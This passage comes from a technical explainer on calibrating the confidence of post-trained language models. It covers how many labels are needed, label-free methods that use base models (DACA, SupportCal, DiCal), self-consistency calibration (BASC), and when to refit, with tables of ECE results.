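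Adding combinations of subject and language to the list takes more labels. Estimating an accuracy near 80% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 250 labelled answers. Five subjects, four languages and ten confidence levels make 200 combinations, which would take about 50,000 labels. Without the combinations of subject and language, about 12,500 would be enough if the answers are evenly spread, because each answer counts towards both a subject and a language.

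Fitting Platt scaling in each group takes fewer labelled answers, because it estimates only two numbers per group. A hundred answers per group would be a reasonable start, or 2,000 for the 20 combinations of subject and language. That is still a lot when an expert has to check every answer.

### Using the base model instead of labels

Unlabelled questions are much easier to collect than labelled ones, and base models tend to be well calibrated because of how they learn. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (NeurIPS 2025) introduces a method called disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), which uses unlabelled questions to fit a temperature that brings a post-trained model's probabilities closer to those of its base model.

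The simplest way to do this is to choose the T that minimizes the average of

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ), with q = softmax(z / T)

where p contains the base model's probabilities for the options on a question and z contains the post-trained model's logits. This is the same as ordinary temperature scaling with the base model's probabilities in place of the right answers.

But this simple version makes the model underconfident, because the two models' top answers sometimes differ. Suppose the post-trained model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with confidence 0.95, and the base model gives "yes" a probability of only 0.30. Temperature scaling can't lower the 0.95 past 0.5, and even reaching 0.5 would take an infinite T, so every question like this raises the fitted T.

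The base model's 0.30 is also a poor estimate of the probability that "yes" is right. Post-training usually makes a model more accurate, so when the two models disagree, the base model's probabilities underestimate how often the post-trained model is right.

For example, suppose a base model and its post-trained version answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The base model has a confidence of 0.70 in every answer and gets 70 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. The post-trained model has a confidence of 0.95 in every answer and gets 80 right. They agree on 80 questions and are both right on 65 of them. On the other 20, the post-trained model is right 15 times and the base model five times.

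| How T is fitted | T | New confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the base model, on all 100 questions | 6.0 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| To the base model, only where the two agree (DACA) | 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| To the right answers | 2.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Over all 100 questions, the base model gives the post-trained model's answers an average probability of 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62, and the fitted temperature brings the post-trained model's average confidence to the same value. DACA leaves out the 20 disagreements when fitting T but applies T to every answer, which reduces the underconfidence from 18 points to 10.

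The last 10 points are the difference in accuracy between the two models. Even if a base model is perfectly calibrated, its confidence matches its own accuracy, not the other model's. In practice the gap may be smaller, because a base model is probably more confident than usual on questions where the two models agree.

The DACA experiments used MMLU exam questions, with a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects. The table shows ECE averaged over the subjects.

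| Model | Uncorrected | DACA | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

DACA did about as well as temperature scaling with labels. However, temperature scaling had only a small validation set for each subject, and might have outperformed DACA with more labels. Chance also accounts for some of the remaining error, because MMLU has only about 250 test questions per subject.

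The reference can be the base version of a different model. OpenAI doesn't release a base version of GPT-4o, so a test on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, used three small open base models instead. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080, and the best calibrated of the three base models gave the best result.

DACA also helped at each stage of post-training. On the same medical questions, it reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.046 for a version of Llama 3.1 8B with only supervised fine-tuning, and from 0.251 to 0.054 for a version that also had preference training.

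For open-ended questions, the method can have each model judge whether the answer is correct and use the probability it assigns to "yes". On TruthfulQA, this lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5 32B from 0.310 to 0.052.

### Making use of the disagreements

DACA discards a lot of data because post-trained models often disagree with their base models. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared many such pairs and found a median disagreement rate of 29% on MedMCQA and 47% on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. As the disagreements were added back, calibration improved until about half were included, then got worse.

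The DACA paper states that a question pushes T to infinity whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's answer a probability below 1/K, where K is the number of options. This holds for two options but not always for more. Suppose the post-trained model's logits for four options are 2, 1.9, 0 and 0, and the base model's probabilities are 0.20, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.05. The models disagree and 0.20 is less than 1/4, but the best T is about 0.95 because both models strongly favour the same two options. Some questions on which the models disagree are therefore still useful for fitting T.

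Luo, Lin and colleagues derive the exact condition. For each question, let

m = Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ − (average of the zᵢ)

The best T is finite if the weighted average of m over all questions is positive, and infinite otherwise. In the example above, m is 1.73 − 0.975, or about 0.76. For the yes-or-no question with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.30, m is negative.

SupportCal keeps every question but gives disagreements less weight:

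weight = u × c

u = (base model's probability for the post-trained model's answer) / (base model's probability for its own answer)

where c is the average of the same ratio for one or more other base models of similar size. If the base model gives its own answer 0.40 and the post-trained model's answer 0.36, then u is 0.9. With c = 0.8, the question gets a weight of 0.72. If the base model's probabilities are 0.85 and 0.05, u is only 0.06 and the question hardly counts. Questions on which the models agree have a weight of 1.

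The method uses the other base models in case the model's own base is merely unsure about everything. For Qwen2.5 14B on MathQA, the ECE was 0.061 with both DACA and the full method, and 0.084 with weights based on u alone.

| Questions | Models tested | Uncorrected ECE | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 12 | 0.319 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| MathQA | 7 | 0.264 | 0.078 | 0.057 |

SupportCal beat DACA for almost every model, but its improvement over DACA is small compared with the improvement from DACA itself. More than half of the average gain on MathQA came from one model, Yi 1.5 9B, whose ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.113. On a third task, judging the sentiment of tweets, the average ECE fell only from 0.166 to 0.151.

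DiCal (called Dual-Align in the first version of the paper) uses the models' internal layers as well as their final probabilities. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted the activations at every layer of the pre-trained and post-trained models into probabilities for the answer options. When the two models gave the same final answer, their layers also looked similar, and the main difference was the post-trained model's higher final confidence. When the answers differed, the layers were similar at first and then diverged sharply partway through.

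DiCal finds the layer with the largest jump in divergence. It then uses entropy to measure how evenly support for the predicted answer is spread across the layers from that one to the last. It chooses one temperature to match both the base model's final probabilities, as in the simple version of DACA, and the base model's spread of support across layers. Matching the spread gets more weight on questions with a larger jump.

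| Model, on MMLU | Uncorrected ECE | DACA | DiCal | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

These are large gains over DACA, though two other Qwen2.5 models gained much less (from 0.103 to 0.094 with 7 billion parameters, and from 0.110 to 0.092 with 32 billion). It is less clear why the method works. The paper proves an upper limit on a form of calibration error, but the limit includes a term for the base model that DiCal can't reduce. DiCal also needs the activations of both models, so unlike DACA, it can't correct GPT-4o.

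### When the base model is a poor guide

DACA, SupportCal and DiCal all assume that the base model is calibrated on the new task. Experiments by Tan and colleagues show how risky this assumption is. They gave the post-trained model's answer to its base model and used the average probability that the base model assigned to the answer's tokens as the confidence. These are the ECE values for Llama 3.1 8B.

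| Questions | Post-trained model's own probability | Base model's probability | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.091 |

The base model's confidence was always better calibrated than the post-trained model's, but on the last three sets it was still off by 19 to 30 points. The pattern was similar for Qwen2.5 and Olmo 2. Averaging token probabilities may cause part of the error. Someone without labels could not tell whether their task was more like TriviaQA or more like SQuAD.

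Tan and colleagues also trained a simple conversion from the post-trained model's activations to the base model's, so that the base model needn't run every time. It worked equally well on question sets it hadn't been trained on, whereas temperature scaling lost accuracy. But on the four factual sets, this label-free method did worse than a temperature fitted to labelled answers from another of those sets, with an average ECE of about 0.20 compared with roughly 0.15.

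Base models are an even worse guide to reasoning models. Zollo and colleagues tested five Qwen3 reasoning models on mathematics and factual questions, and used each one's base model to score the final answer without the reasoning. On GSM8K, the root-mean-square calibration error was 0.81. The reasoning models got about 91% of these problems right, so nearly all of that error must be underconfidence. A base model can't easily identify the correct answer to a long calculation without the working.

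Including the reasoning reduced the error to 0.40, but the AUROC, averaged over the five question sets, was then between 0.34 and 0.43 for every model. This means that the base models tended to give wrong responses more confidence than right ones. The DACA paper did report good results for Qwen3 8B, but on multiple-choice questions for which the model's confidence was the probability of a single letter.

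### Without labels or a base model

Zollo and colleagues propose a method that needs neither, binary agreement for self-consistency calibration (BASC). It asks the model each calibration question twice and records whether the answers agree. It then uses isotonic regression to predict agreement from the first answer's token probability, where an ordinary correction would predict correctness. If 100 first answers have a confidence of 0.95 and the second answer agrees with 80 of them, the fitted correction replaces 0.95 with 0.80. Once the correction is fitted, the model answers each new question only once.

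Repeating a question once gives little information about that question, but the map depends only on the average over many questions. At any given confidence, the rate of agreement with one extra answer is, on average, the same as with a hundred.

BASC can also train a predictor of agreement from the model's activations and then correct its output. The table shows averages over 36 combinations of reasoning model and question set, with 400 calibration questions from each set.

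| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, uncorrected | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probability, corrected with agreement | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Predictor trained and corrected with agreement | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Predictor trained and corrected with labels | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

A version of the predictor that reads only text, using another model to represent it, did almost as well as the one that used activations (ECE 0.083, AUROC 0.705). Because this version doesn't need activations, the method is also an option for commercial services.

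BASC calibrates confidence to agreement, so however much unlabelled data it uses, its confidence will match accuracy only as far as agreement does. The corrected token probabilities had an average ECE of 0.045 on mathematics but 0.094 on factual questions, where models may be more likely to repeat the same mistake.

For multiple-choice questions, another method is to average the probabilities over different orders of the answer options, which requires several calls to the model for every question. In the SupportCal experiments, this method did worse than SupportCal on average but better for four of the 19 combinations of model and question set. On MathQA, for example, it gave Llama 3 8B an ECE of 0.018, compared with 0.061 with SupportCal.

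### When to refit

**A new model version.** Even modest further training can make a temperature out of date. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) calibrated Qwen3 1.7B with labels, then trained it for five rounds on its own answers to factual questions. They compared the original temperature with one refitted with labels and one chosen without labels. The last was the temperature at which the new version's probabilities had the same average entropy (spread over the options) as those of the calibrated original. The table also includes an 8-billion-parameter model.

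| Training | ECE with old T | With matched entropy | With new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the model's own answers | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| The same, with focal loss | 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| On reference answers only (8B) | 0.247 | 0.057 | 0.059 |

Matching entropy worked nearly as well as using new labels, but it relies on accuracy staying about the same. The smaller model's accuracy on the test questions barely changed, from 57.3% before training on its own answers to 56.7% after. If a new version were much more accurate, matching the old entropy would leave it underconfident. A new temperature also couldn't repair all the damage, such as the fall in accuracy from 87% to 80% among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence.

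A new prompt can change a model's stated confidence without changing its accuracy, as happened when Wu and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 for three candidate answers. A correction fitted to the old prompt would then adjust for an error that is no longer there. Refitting it usually means rerunning the calibration questions with the new prompt and grading any answers that have changed.

If the calibration set records the type of each question, you can refit the correction to a new mix of types without new labelled answers. In the opening example, you would give mathematics nine times the weight of trivia and get a corrected confidence of 0.64. Separate maps for the two subjects would need no change. Types of question that weren't in the calibration set do need new labelled answers.

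**A new grading rule.** When the rule for grading answers changes, the accuracy that confidence has to match can change too. Lin and colleagues graded the same Qwen2.5 72B repairs of security weaknesses in three ways: 3.7% matched the reference exactly, 16.0% brought the code closer to it, and 70.2% passed an automatic security check. A map fitted under the strictest rule would be underconfident by more than 60 percentage points under the most lenient one. Only regrading can fix this, since none of the label-free methods takes the grading rule into account.

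If it is unclear whether anything important has changed, grading 100 recent answers is a quick check. With accuracy near 80%, the standard error is 4 points, so a 10-point gap between average confidence and accuracy would usually stand out. It is best to compare the two within each major kind of question as well, because the overall gap can be zero even when the gaps within each kind are not, as in the opening example.
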